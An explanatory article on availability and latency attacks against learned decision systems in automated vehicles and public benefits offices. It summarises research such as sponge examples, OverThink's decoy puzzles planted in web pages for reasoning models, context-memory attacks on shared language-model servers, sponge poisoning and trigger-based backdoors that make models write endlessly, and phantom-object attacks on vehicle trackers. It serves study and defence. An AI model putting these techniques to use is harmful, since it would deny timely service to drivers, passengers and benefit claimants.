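# Availability attacks on automated vehicles and public decision systems

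## What is an availability attack on a decision system?

An availability attack is a deliberate act that keeps a system from giving a usable decision when someone needs it. The system might control a driverless taxi or sort unemployment claims for a state agency. An attacker can succeed by delaying or preventing the decision, without changing what the system decides.

The idea belongs to computer security, which uses a triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to it. This includes "protecting personal privacy and proprietary information", according to *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means timely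 and reliable access to information, so a record that arrives late was unavailable when it was needed, even if it is complete.

Research on attacks against machine learning long concentrated on confidentiality and integrity. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues drew attention to availability with inputs that increase a model's energy use and running time. They urged designers of real-time systems with learned components to plan for attacks on availability.

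The standard definitions for learned systems come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST plans to update annually. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's or programs' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly on its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the people in the training data or about the model.

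Machine-learning researchers also use "availability attack" to mean availability poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that its accuracy collapses on all kinds of input and the model becomes unusable. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, researchers fed a spam filter training emails that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject real messages. Such a filter still answers promptly, but its answers are unreliable, so ordinary accuracy checks usually expose the attack. Those checks can miss an attack on timing, because the answers may stay correct.

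### Late, missing and wrong

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of an automated vehicle. The software might make a wrong decision by labelling her as a drifting plastic bag, or it might label her correctly but a second late, after a vehicle moving at 50 km/h has covered another 14 metres. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that a vehicle that perceives a pedestrian one second late may in effect not have perceived her in time to act. Whether a one-second delay leaves enough time depends on how far ahead the vehicle plans and what it does when information is overdue.

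Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to try to collect pandemic benefits fraudulently. Each success would have been a wrong decision, paying someone who had no right to the money. If someone had instead taken the identity check offline for two weeks, honest claimants would have had to wait for their benefits, even if nobody collected any fraudulently. A correct award that arrives after the rent is due doesn't undo the missed payment. Claimants left waiting might also have had no decision to appeal, unlike those who are wrongly refused.

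Defenders can detect a late answer with a simple timer, whereas detecting a wrong answer requires some independent idea of the right one. It is harder to decide what the system should do once the timer runs out.

Engineers describe lateness with two terms. The deadline is the time by which a result must be ready, and the slack is the time left over when the result arrives. Gu and colleagues write it as

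S = d − f

where d is the deadline and f the finishing time. Negative slack means a missed deadline. Say a vehicle must process each camera image within 100 milliseconds and normally takes 60. Its slack is 40 milliseconds. An attack that adds 30 milliseconds uses up most of the slack and changes nothing on the road, while one that adds 50 makes the result 10 milliseconds late. The arithmetic for a benefits office is the same, with days for milliseconds: an office that must decide within 21 days and usually takes 15 has six days of slack.

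The effect of a missed deadline depends on the system. In a hard real-time system, a single miss counts as failure of the whole system. Many other systems can tolerate an isolated miss, since a new camera image arrives almost immediately, but not a long run of them. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters report the number of consecutive misses, the time a system takes to recover after the attack stops, and the backlog at that point. The backlog is probably the most important figure for a benefits office, because old claims, unlike old camera images, still have to be processed.

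### The two systems, stage by stage

An automated vehicle runs through a chain of stages many times a second, with people available remotely as a backup. A public decision system is software, learned or rule-based, that a public body uses to make or prepare decisions about people. Its chain of stages takes days or weeks. The table lists the stages of both systems, with an example of how an adversary could stop each one.

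| Stage | What happens there | How an adversary can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle:** sensing | Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite receivers record the surroundings and the vehicle's position | Drown a receiver in interference, or blind a sensor |
| Perception | Learned models turn the recordings into a list of objects, and a tracker links those objects from one image to the next | Present a scene that creates far more work than usual |
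| Planning | Software chooses a path and a speed | Hold up the list of objects, or stage a scene that calls for a cautious halt |
| Control | Software turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration | Delay the plan until it no longer fits the road |
| Remote assistance | People at a distance answer questions from a driverless vehicle | Cut the radio link, or create more questions than the staff can answer |
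| **Public body:** intake | A website, call centre or office receives claims and checks identity | Flood the website, or file masses of false claims |
| Scoring | Software works out entitlement or ranks claims by risk | Disable a database that the software consults |
| Human review | Caseworkers examine doubtful claims | Provoke so many fraud alerts that the queue stops moving |
| Notice | The body tells the claimant the result and releases payment | Disable the portal, the mailing system or the payment link |

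In either chain, a delay at one stage delays the stages after it. Gu and colleagues note that late detection leads to late planning and then late braking. An attacker can therefore target only the weakest stage. The two chains depend on people differently. Remote assistants help only when the vehicle's software needs them, so a vehicle may drive for some time without its link to them. Caseworkers, however, must review every doubtful claim, and more computing power does not make them read faster.

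### Why a yearly average says little

Engineers were measuring availability long before anyone attacked a neural network. *Availability*, a NASA reference (Adams, 2016), defines it as the probability that a repairable item performs its intended function at a given time or over a given period. Reliability is stricter, since it is the probability that the item gets through the whole period without failing. A system that fails often but recovers in seconds can be highly available and quite unreliable.

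Over the long run, availability settles at a steady value:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, here the average running time before something breaks, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. The fraction is therefore the share of each cycle of running and repair in which the system works. A system that runs for 999 hours on average and then needs one hour of repair has an availability of 99.9%. IEEE, the engineering association, calls this inherent availability because it counts only active repair time as downtime. Operational availability also counts administrative and other delays, so it is usually lower.

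Google's *Availability Table* allows a service with 99.9% availability 8.76 hours of outage a year, or 43.2 minutes a month. Availability is lower for a system that needs several such stages to work at once. If the stages are identical, *Formulas* (Adams, 2017) raises the availability of one stage to the power of the number of stages. Five stages at 99.9% each give about 99.5% for the system, or nearly 44 hours of outage a year. This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently, but an attacker may well cause failures that are not independent.

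Average availability is misleading mainly because an attacker can choose when an outage happens. A system that is available 99.9% of the time can be down for 8.76 hours a year. If those hours fall at random, the chance that they cover any particular moment is one in a thousand. But an attacker can put them all on the last working day for filing a claim, and the office will still report 99.9% for the year. For a vehicle, the same allowance is 31,536 seconds, so it could lose its perception for one second at each of 31,536 moments when somebody stepped into the road and still meet the target.

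The formula is sound. The problem is that its usual application assumes failures occur at a constant rate, regardless of how long the item has been running. Adams states this assumption openly and considers it suitable when the main causes of failure are random stresses from outside. An attacker is outside but hardly random, since he can wait for a bad moment and strike again as soon as the repair is done. Adams also distinguishes availability at a point in time from availability averaged over an interval. Against an attacker, the relevant figure is availability at the hour of greatest need.

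Some operators have already moved away from counting hours. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes measuring availability as the share of requests that succeed, because a worldwide service is nearly always working somewhere. This measure is also better for decision systems, because an outage in a busy hour counts for more than one at night. But it still gives every request the same weight, even though the most important request may be one in a million.

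Probability still has a place in analysing these attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reject the argument that security failures cannot be modelled probabilistically because they are deliberate. They recall that people once made much the same claim about software faults, and think both claims misunderstand the nature of the uncertainty. This seems right, because a defender does not know whether or when an attack will come, and a probability can express that ignorance. But a log of past breakdowns is a poor source for that probability. Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi, in *Model-Based Evaluation*, describe a long and rich history of quantitative models for accidental failure and much less use of them for security.

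### Three routes to a stoppage

The entries in the table come down to three routes.

An adversary can attack a decision system's availability by exhausting a resource it needs. The most obvious resource is processor time. A latency attack uses crafted inputs or a tampered model to make computation slower or more resource-intensive. An adversary can also exhaust memory, battery charge or human attention, so a burst of false fraud alerts counts as an availability attack, as does overloading an object detector.

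An adversary can also cut off an input or a link. Jamming overwhelms a satellite receiver or a radio with interference until it yields no usable signal. An adversary can similarly block a benefits system's access to the register that holds claimants' earnings. The software may still work correctly but lack the data it needs.

Finally, an adversary can trigger the system's own safeguards. Designers build these systems to stop when something seems wrong. A vehicle that cannot safely continue its trip seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, and a benefits office may freeze payments that look fraudulent. Someone who learns what triggers these safeguards can trigger them at will. Gu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their definition of a latency attack because the system does no extra computation. That is reasonable for a study of how much computation a system uses, but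 a passenger in a stopped taxi or a claimant with a frozen payment is affected the same way whatever the cause.

One route can also lead to another. A slowed perception stage may trip a timer, which may then stop the vehicle. A very strict timer can therefore help an attacker, since a modest slowdown is enough to halt the vehicle, while a lax one leaves the vehicle driving on old information.

### Crafted inputs and network floods

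The best-known availability attack is the network flood, or denial of service, in which an attacker sends a server so much traffic that other people cannot get through. Meadows explains in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* that the attack ties up resources before the two sides have established who they are, so rules about who may use the service come too late to stop it. Operators instead limit the rate of requests, filter out suspicious traffic and buy spare capacity.

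The load on a system is roughly the number of requests multiplied by the work each one causes. A flood increases the number of requests, while a crafted input increases the work a single request causes. Gu and colleagues stress that one well-formed input of ordinary size can cause a disproportionate amount of computation inside a model, and that such inputs therefore often pass filters that count requests or measure their size. They compare this to older attacks on conventional software, such as choosing entries for a lookup table so that they all land in the same slot, which slows every search.

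A vehicle's cameras deliver images at a set rate, so a bystander cannot make them deliver more but can influence how much work each image causes. An attacker can affect both the number of inputs a public body receives and the work each one causes. A public body can also be flooded with claims that are each valid in form and arrive through the normal channel. *Availability Policies*, a set of textbook slides, has a definition that fits, in which one group of users makes a service unavailable to another for longer than a defined maximum waiting time. The definition presumes that the service would otherwise have had enough resources, so an office with too few staff to keep up in an ordinary week can have a long queue without being under attack.

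Attacking with crafted inputs can be harder than flooding a system with requests. A flood requires little knowledge of its target, whereas most early latency attacks in Gu and colleagues' survey assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker could inspect the model's internals and calculate which changes to an input would slow it most. Later attacks need less access, and some use only the time a service takes to reply.

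## How can an ordinary-looking input make a learned model run slowly?

A plain image classifier does almost the same arithmetic for every picture. It scales the picture to a fixed size, passes it through a fixed stack of layers and returns a label, so a photograph of an empty road costs about as much as one of a traffic jam. Somebody who controls only the picture has little chance of slowing it down. (Object detectors are more exposed, because their later stages do more work as the number of candidate objects grows.)

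Many other models do less work on easy inputs, which saves time and energy because most inputs are easy. Some chips skip multiplications by zero. Some networks stop computing once their confidence score is high enough, and a language model stops generating text when its answer is complete. These shortcuts reduce the average work per input but not the maximum. In a latency attack, the attacker looks for inputs that allow none of them. The Cambridge researchers who introduced such attacks warned on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, particularly about custom chips whose optimisations widen the gap between the average and the worst case.

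### The amplification factor

To compare attacks, researchers divide a cost under attack by the same cost for a comparable ordinary input. This ratio is the amplification factor. Gu and colleagues define it as

AF = M(attack input) / median of M(matched ordinary inputs)

where M is the cost of interest, such as running time, energy, number of operations or length of output. If a model normally takes 60 milliseconds for an image and an attack makes it take 90, the factor for time is 1.5.

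Choosing comparable ordinary inputs is the difficult part. A long document takes longer to translate than a short sentence, but that doesn't make it an attack. The ordinary inputs therefore have to be similar to the attack input in task and length, and the experimenter has to run them on the same model with the same settings, hardware and load. If the attacker altered an ordinary input, the original is the right comparison. Experimenters also shouldn't select ordinary inputs by the quantity under attack, such as output length. If they compared a prompt that provokes a 10,000-word answer only with other prompts that get 10,000-word answers, they would find no amplification.

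Even a well-matched factor can mislead. It can be large merely because an ordinary input uses very few resources. A tenfold increase in operations may also cause much less than a tenfold increase in time, since chips spend much of their time moving data rather than multiplying. Gu and colleagues also complain that most papers report the extra resources the victim uses but not the resources the attacker used to cause the increase.

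### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the first such attacks, sponge examples, in 2020. The inputs were no larger than ordinary ones, and the team found most of them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. They started with a pool of random sentences or images, ran each one through the model and measured how much time or energy it took. They kept the tenth that took the most, combined and altered these to make a new pool, and repeated the process, for up to a thousand rounds in some experiments. An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the model's internals, as long as they can time its replies.

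The team also considered an attacker who could read the model's parameters, and one who couldn't query the target and had to reuse sponge examples found on another model. They ran their tests on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a simulated accelerator (a chip designed for neural networks). They assumed that the system didn't limit the rate of requests and handled one input at a time. Real services often limit requests and handle several inputs at once, so the experiments are better evidence about models than about whole services.

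### Zeros that a chip can no longer skip

A neuron in a typical network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Many neurons therefore output zero for any given image. Multiplying these zeros by the next layer's weights cannot affect the result, so some accelerators detect them and skip the multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which, on average, 44% of a network's operations were unnecessary for this reason. A chip that skipped them processed inputs 1.37 times as fast and used half the energy.

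An attacker can remove this saving by finding an image that makes fewer neurons output zero. The model's label for the image can stay the same, but the chip can skip less work, so it uses more energy and may take longer. The attack depends on the hardware, because ordinary graphics processors generally multiply by zero just as they do by any other number.

The attack can also raise energy use only up to a limit, which is low for many image classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues found that ResNet-18, a common classifier, processed ordinary images on the simulated accelerator using 87% of the energy it would have used with no skipping. Even an image that produced no zeros could therefore raise its energy use by a factor of only 1/0.87, or about 1.15. The sponge images raised it much less, from about 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules per image, and the researchers reported increases of 1–3% across seven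 networks. On a real graphics processor, the differences were too small to observe reliably.

Gu and colleagues report that a later study, *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025), found at most about 3% extra energy use on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. For images, that failure to reproduce them makes little practical difference, because the original paper and the later one both reported an effect of a few percent. If running time rose as much as energy, a 60-millisecond perception step would take less than 62 milliseconds. The failed reproduction is much weaker evidence about language models, where other groups have since reported large slowdowns.

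An attack can add more to a chip's work when nearly all of that work depends on how active the network is, as in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) presents two attacks on these networks, and Gu and colleagues summarise the results. When the attacker tailored the change to each input, the number of operations rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 and at least 98% of the predictions stayed the same. But the tailoring took about four minutes per input on one dataset, which is far too slow for attacking a live sensor. A single pattern, computed once and applied to every input, is much more practical, but it raised the number of operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24.

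### Keeping a network unsure

A multi-exit network can stop at several points, called exits. After the first few layers, a small classifier makes a prediction and gives it a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the network returns the prediction, and otherwise it continues to the next exit. Clear pictures therefore go through fewer layers than confusing ones. The attacker alters a picture slightly so that every early score stays below the threshold, which makes the network run all its layers on a picture it would normally have classified at the first exit.

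Gu and colleagues report that an attack called DeepSloth did this, removing 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. When the attacker could inspect the model, the attack also lowered accuracy by 75–99%, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have exposed it.

The DeepSloth paper also tested a network split between a small device and a cloud server. The device ran the first layers, answered when its confidence was high and sent everything else to the cloud. The attack forced 96% of pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to the cloud, and 99.97% of those from Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with two hundred classes.

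| Dataset | Ordinary latency | Latency under attack | Added latency | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms | about 10.5 ms | about 22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms | about 3.6 ms | about 1.5 |

The latency under attack is the same in both rows because nearly every picture is sent to the cloud. The slowdown factors differ because the ordinary latencies do. Without an attack, the device classifies almost all CIFAR-10 pictures itself, but its confidence is often too low to do so with Tiny ImageNet. If we assume that local answers take almost no time, the averages imply that about 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures went to the cloud, compared with about two thirds of the Tiny ImageNet ones, so the attack could add less delay on Tiny ImageNet. An operator with a 10-millisecond deadline would learn more from the 11-millisecond latency under attack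 than from either factor.

The paper's headline figure of 1.5–5 times is the ratio of the added latency to the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spent altering each picture.

Other designs that adjust their computation to the input have the same weakness. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, an attack called ILFO made adaptive image networks carry out up to 100% of the operations they would otherwise have saved, and another attack slowed multi-exit language classifiers by up to five times. Some large language models send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, which may be on different chips. Simple repetitive prompts can send every piece to the same experts, overloading a few chips while the others sit idle. Such prompts raised the latency of the openly available model Mixtral-8x7B by a factor of 3.06.

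### Making a model write too much

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes another round of computation, and the model continues until it produces an end signal or reaches a limit set by the operator. The total computation for an answer is roughly the computation per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so an attacker can increase it greatly by delaying the end signal.

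Unfamiliar text also makes the input longer. A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are common words and word fragments, and the model splits any other word into several tokens. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a rare 16-letter word becomes four tokens, while the same word with one wrong letter becomes seven. They attribute most of the slowdown in their language experiments to more input tokens, more output tokens, and internal computation that grows with both. The table gives some of their results for time on a graphics processor, relative to natural text of the same size, when the attacker could inspect the model.

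| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10.2 | 20.6 |
| Translating English to French | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Translating English to German | 1.5 | 24.2 |

The effect varies widely with the task. Random text also slows some of these models a fair amount, so even an unskilled attacker can do it. Sponge examples reused on a translator the attacker had never queried increased time and energy use by factors of about 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 when the attacker targeted a translator whose internals he could inspect.

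The same team then attacked Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service they knew nothing about. They sent 50-character texts one at a time and used only the response time to guide their search for slow inputs. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest sponge example took 6 seconds. Some of these short texts produced translations thousands of characters long. The work took about 200,000 queries, all well formed and paid for. The team reported the problem to Microsoft.

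The resulting factor of 6,000 is the most famous number in this literature, but it is the ratio of the slowest reply time to an average one, so it describes an extreme rather than a typical attack. The researchers also could not see inside the service. They suspected that Azure was storing earlier translations, because slow texts became fast when they sent them again. Their results on their own hardware, with factors up to 43, are probably a better guide to how much of the slowdown comes from the model itself.

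Later work on translation supports the mechanism. In NMTSloth, Gu and colleagues changed a single character or token and raised running time on an ordinary processor by between 85% and 3,153% across three translation systems. NMTSloth also examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 of them allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs. An attack that always reaches the limit lengthens the output by a factor equal to the limit divided by the ordinary length. If an ordinary translation is 20 tokens long, the same attack has a factor of 30 with a limit of 600 and a factor of 5 with a limit of 100, so large factors partly reflect the operator's settings.

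Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give an attacker much more opportunity to slow them down, because the number of steps varies widely between questions and operators have to allow enough steps for hard ones. Gu and colleagues report the results of two attacks on these models, OverThink (2025) and ReasoningBomb (2026).

OverThink hides decoy puzzles in public content, such as a web page, that a model may read while answering someone else's question. The model works through the puzzle and still answers the question correctly. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 times with general-purpose decoys, and by up to 7.8 times with decoys fitted to the surrounding text. The attacker never has to contact the service, so blocking his account would not help. However, the model must read his page, and he may not be able to arrange that.

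With ReasoningBomb, the attacker sends the prompts himself. These short prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries did. ReasoningBomb also reports a ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt. Harmless prompts also often get answers much longer than themselves, so the amplification factor is six to seven rather than 286.7.

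Images can have the same effect on models that describe pictures. An attack called Verbose Images made four such models write about eight times as much on average. One of them took about twice as long to respond, and another took about 24 times as long.

### Delays for other users

In all the experiments so far, the slow reply goes to whoever sent the input or asked the question. But commercial language models process requests from many people on the same hardware. The server keeps intermediate results for every unfinished answer in a shared memory, the KV cache, and each new token takes up more of it. When this memory is full, new requests must wait, and the server may suspend a half-finished answer to make room.

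Fill and Squeeze attacks this arrangement. The attacker first fills the memory so that other people's requests queue behind his own, then repeatedly forces the server to suspend answers. Gu and colleagues report that the wait for the first token of a reply grew by a factor of 20 to 280, although the attacker had no access to the model's internals. In the configurations tested, long answers alone did less harm than pressure on the memory and the scheduler. Timing only the attacker's requests could miss most of the damage.

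Sharing can also turn a modest amplification into a long delay. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average time a request spends in the system is

T = 1 / (capacity − load)

If a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 45, its average response time is about 18 milliseconds. At 90 requests a second the average rises to 100 milliseconds, and at 99 it reaches one second. How much an attack slows other users therefore depends heavily on how busy the server already was.

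GateDrain, another attack in the survey, exploits this. It targets the same kind of split system as DeepSloth, in which a device sends uncertain inputs to the cloud. Altered images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which gave the cloud 2.16 times as much work without requests from any new source. In a model of a cloud service already near its capacity, the attack also slowed responses for users who had sent only ordinary images. Their 99th percentile response time, within which 99% of requests finish, rose by a factor of 10.46 in the main case and by factors of 2.26 to 12.8 under different patterns of arrival.

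A public agency that rents a model on shared hardware could presumably be affected in the same way. The model's replies would slow down even though nobody had sent the agency anything unusual, and its staff would find nothing wrong in their own records.

### Slowness built into the model

An attacker who can tamper with a model can make it run slowly on ordinary inputs. Cinà and colleagues call their version of this attack sponge poisoning. They consider a customer who pays another company to train a model, or a group of organisations that train one together by pooling updates. The attacker controls some of the updates, and the customer checks only that the finished model is accurate.

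Training normally adjusts a model's weights to make its prediction errors as small as possible. In the updates he controls, the attacker changes the goal to

minimise: prediction error − λ × activity

Activity here is an approximate count of the neurons with non-zero outputs, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. The model learns to predict well while keeping as many neurons active as possible, so an accelerator has few zeros to skip on any input. The measure from the original sponge examples, which rewards large outputs rather than a high count, mostly failed to raise energy use when tried instead, because the same neurons produced bigger numbers. With that measure, accuracy on one dataset of faces also fell from 77% to as low as 19%.

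They tested two image classifiers on three datasets, with the attacker controlling 5–15% of the training updates. The larger classifier, VGG16, used 1.30 times as much energy as a clean model on CIFAR-10, 1.35 times as much on German traffic signs and 1.57 times as much on the faces. Accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the clean models' and sometimes improved. The attacker's share of the updates hardly mattered. On the faces, energy use was 1.56 times the clean model's at 5% and 1.57 times at 15%.

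These increases are far larger than the 1–3% from sponge images, probably because the attacker can shape every weight in the model instead of a single picture. On the faces, the clean VGG16 used 63% of the energy it would have needed without skipping, so an attack could multiply its energy use by at most about 1.6, and this one almost reached that limit. But all of these figures are for energy rather than time, and they come from a simulated accelerator, so they don't show that a poisoned model would miss a deadline on a real chip.

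A customer could measure energy use as well as accuracy before accepting a model. Cinà and colleagues point out that it is hard to know what energy use to expect, because their clean models differed considerably in how much they saved by skipping zeros, and that an attacker can choose λ to stay under a known limit. They also tried to repair poisoned models by training them further with the sign of the activity term reversed. This worked well on the faces, but for VGG16 on traffic signs it removed only a small part of the extra energy use and lowered accuracy by about three points. A full repair took as much computation as training a new model, so they advise discarding the poisoned one, which is not much help to a customer who outsourced the training because he couldn't afford to do it himself.

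An attacker can also alter a model after its training. SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, changes the model's parameters and needs only a few data samples. Gu and colleagues report that it raised energy use by 1.4–13.1%, less than sponge poisoning did, but changed the model much less.

Tampering with a model can also lengthen its answers. According to the same survey, poisoning less than 1% of a language model's training data was enough to make it write endlessly whenever a chosen trigger appeared, and the effect survived later safety training. Another attack planted a trigger in models that plan a vehicle's driving from camera images. When a particular pattern of reflections appeared in an image, the model gave an abnormally long response and so took longer to plan.

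Another attack suppressed the end signal for every input by changing between one and four bits of a language model's stored weights. To induce such changes through hardware faults, an attacker must have physical access to the machine or run a program on it. Input filters don't help against this attack because the inputs are ordinary, but a token limit enforced outside the model still works.

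## How can a vehicle's perception be overloaded?

The neural network inside an object detector, like a plain image classifier, does almost the same amount of arithmetic on every image, but the two steps after it are easier to slow. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate detections, and a tracker links the remaining ones to objects in earlier images. Both steps take longer when the network reports more objects, so an attacker can slow them by making it report objects that don't exist, which researchers call phantom objects.

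### Removing duplicate boxes

A detector makes predictions at thousands of positions in an image at once. Each prediction has a box, a label and a confidence score, and a single car usually produces many overlapping boxes. NMS keeps the best of them and discards the rest. Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, describe the most common version. The software first discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, commonly 0.25. If too many boxes remain, it keeps only the most confident ones, up to a fixed limit. It then takes the most confident box and measures how much each of the others overlaps it, using a ratio called intersection over union:

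IoU = area the two boxes share / area the two boxes cover together

If the IoU is above a second threshold, typically 0.45 to 0.5, the software treats the other box as a duplicate and deletes it. It then repeats the process with the highest-confidence box still on the list until none are left.

Suppose 100 boxes crowd around one car. The first round takes 99 comparisons and deletes 99 boxes, and the work is over. If the 100 boxes don't overlap, no round deletes anything, so the software makes 99 comparisons, then 98, then 97 and so on. For n boxes the total is

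n(n − 1) / 2

which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Ten times as many boxes need about a hundred times as many comparisons, so the cost grows with the square of n. An attacker therefore wants phantom boxes that are confident enough to pass the first threshold and small or scattered enough not to overlap.

Running time can grow much more slowly than the number of comparisons, because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that an attack called Groundswell raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. The maximum possible number of comparisons rose by a factor of more than 35,000, but the time per image on a desktop graphics card rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also lost 82% of its original detections. Under a gentler version of the attack, it kept 64% of them and took 24 milliseconds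 per image.

### Phantom Sponges and Overload

An earlier attack, Daedalus, produced dense false boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) couldn't remove, but it was mainly meant to corrupt the detector's results. Phantom Sponges (2023) was designed to increase the detector's processing time. The attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every image, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything while the vehicle drives. The pattern creates phantom boxes and preserves the real detections.

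According to Muller and colleagues, Phantom Sponges lengthened detection time by 45%. When they ran the attack themselves, the result depended heavily on the images the attacker had used to compute the pattern. Patterns computed from dark images produced phantoms only on dark surfaces, such as roads and shadows.

Overload, from the same year, computes a separate pattern for each image and concentrates the phantoms in emptier parts of the picture, where they overlap less. It produced over 24,000 objects on YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used detector, and Gu and colleagues report that it could increase an image's processing time tenfold. But each pattern takes about three minutes to compute, during which a camera running at 30 images a second captures another 5,400 images.

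Both attacks change pixels all over the digital image. An attacker who can do that to a moving vehicle has presumably already broken into its computer and could do damage in simpler ways. The attacker also has to know the detector well. EVADE, a later re-evaluation, found that these attacks fail when the victim uses a different version or size of the model.

Someone with access to the stored model can slow non-maximum suppression without altering any images. In one attack described in Gu and colleagues' survey, flipping 31 bits of a detector's parameters added up to 71.6 milliseconds, a 20.4-fold increase.

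### How a tracker matches objects

The boxes left after NMS describe a single image. To plan a path, the vehicle also has to match the cyclist in this image to the cyclist in the last one and estimate her speed. The tracker keeps a list of tracks, each recording one object's position and motion.

When a new image arrives, the tracker predicts where each track should now be, often with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. It then scores how well each of its M tracks fits each of the N new detections, and uses these M × N scores to find the best overall pairing. The time needed to find that pairing can grow with the cube of M or N, whichever is larger. With 20 tracks and 20 detections, the tracker computes 400 scores, which takes very little time.

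The tracker then updates the matched tracks and opens new ones for unmatched detections. It doesn't immediately delete a track that has lost its object, because a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van will probably come out on the other side. A typical setting keeps a lost track for 30 images, or one second at 30 images a second.

False objects can build up because the tracker keeps lost tracks for R images. If the detector passes on at most D boxes per image, the number of tracks can grow towards R × D. With 300 boxes and 30 images, that is 9,000 tracks, and comparing them with the next 300 detections requires 2.7 million scores instead of 400. A phantom that appears once can add work for the next 30 images, so a limit on detections per image (N) still allows the number of tracks (M) to grow.

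### SlowTrack

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits the tracker's memory. The attack makes phantom boxes appear in one part of the picture and then in another. The boxes in the new position match no existing track, so the tracker opens new tracks for them. Before the tracker deletes the old tracks, the attack makes phantoms reappear where the tracker predicts they will be, so those tracks stay on the list. The attacker has to know the detector's internals but not the tracker's.

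The tests covered 24 cases, combining four detector and tracker pairs with two video datasets and three graphics cards. On average, tracking time increased by 453.8 times its ordinary value, and the time for the whole perception pipeline increased by 28.4 times. The pipeline's increase was much smaller because tracking normally takes up little of the total time.

Results for one tracker, FairMOT, on one of the datasets also greatly raise the tracking average, with increases of between 1,573 and 2,648 times. The median increase across the 24 cases is about 236 times. The table gives times in milliseconds, which are easier to compare with a deadline, for one of the datasets on an RTX 2080 Ti, a card also found in real automated vehicles. The ordinary times are estimates worked back from the reported increases.

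| Tracker | Ordinary time (approx.) | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 21 ms | 199 ms | 411 ms | 1,082 ms |
| FairMOT | 44 ms | 359 ms | 914 ms | 1,731 ms |
| ByteTrack | 60 ms | 188 ms | 427 ms | 621 ms |
| BoT-SORT | 156 ms | 2,460 ms | 3,195 ms | 4,101 ms |

To see what such delays might do to a vehicle, Ma and colleagues added them to the perception stage of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the vehicle came to a crossing with a stop sign. With ten runs of each scenario for each tracker, there were 80 runs per attack. The vehicle crashed in 95% of the runs with SlowTrack's delays and in none of the runs without an attack. The figure of about 30% for earlier attacks is an average of 20% for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload. (The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack,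 but its results table supports 95%.)

The team modelled the delays and injected them instead of running the attack inside the simulator, so these runs are evidence only about the effects of the delays. The team also left open whether the attack would work in the physical world.

Gu and colleagues report more recent measurements of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots and vehicles. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose by a factor of 43, from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. That factor is far below 453.8, but the delay is still long enough to miss several images from a 30-per-second camera. A standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57.19 to 1.08. At that accuracy, the vehicle's list of objects would be nearly useless even if it arrived on time, so if the vehicle crashed under this attack, it would be hard to tell how much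 the delay contributed.

### Laser scanners

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distances with pulses of light and returns a cloud of points. The software usually sorts these points into cells before the neural network processes them. This makes an attack harder to compute. Attackers normally look for small changes with smooth effects, but a point that crosses into another cell changes the result abruptly.

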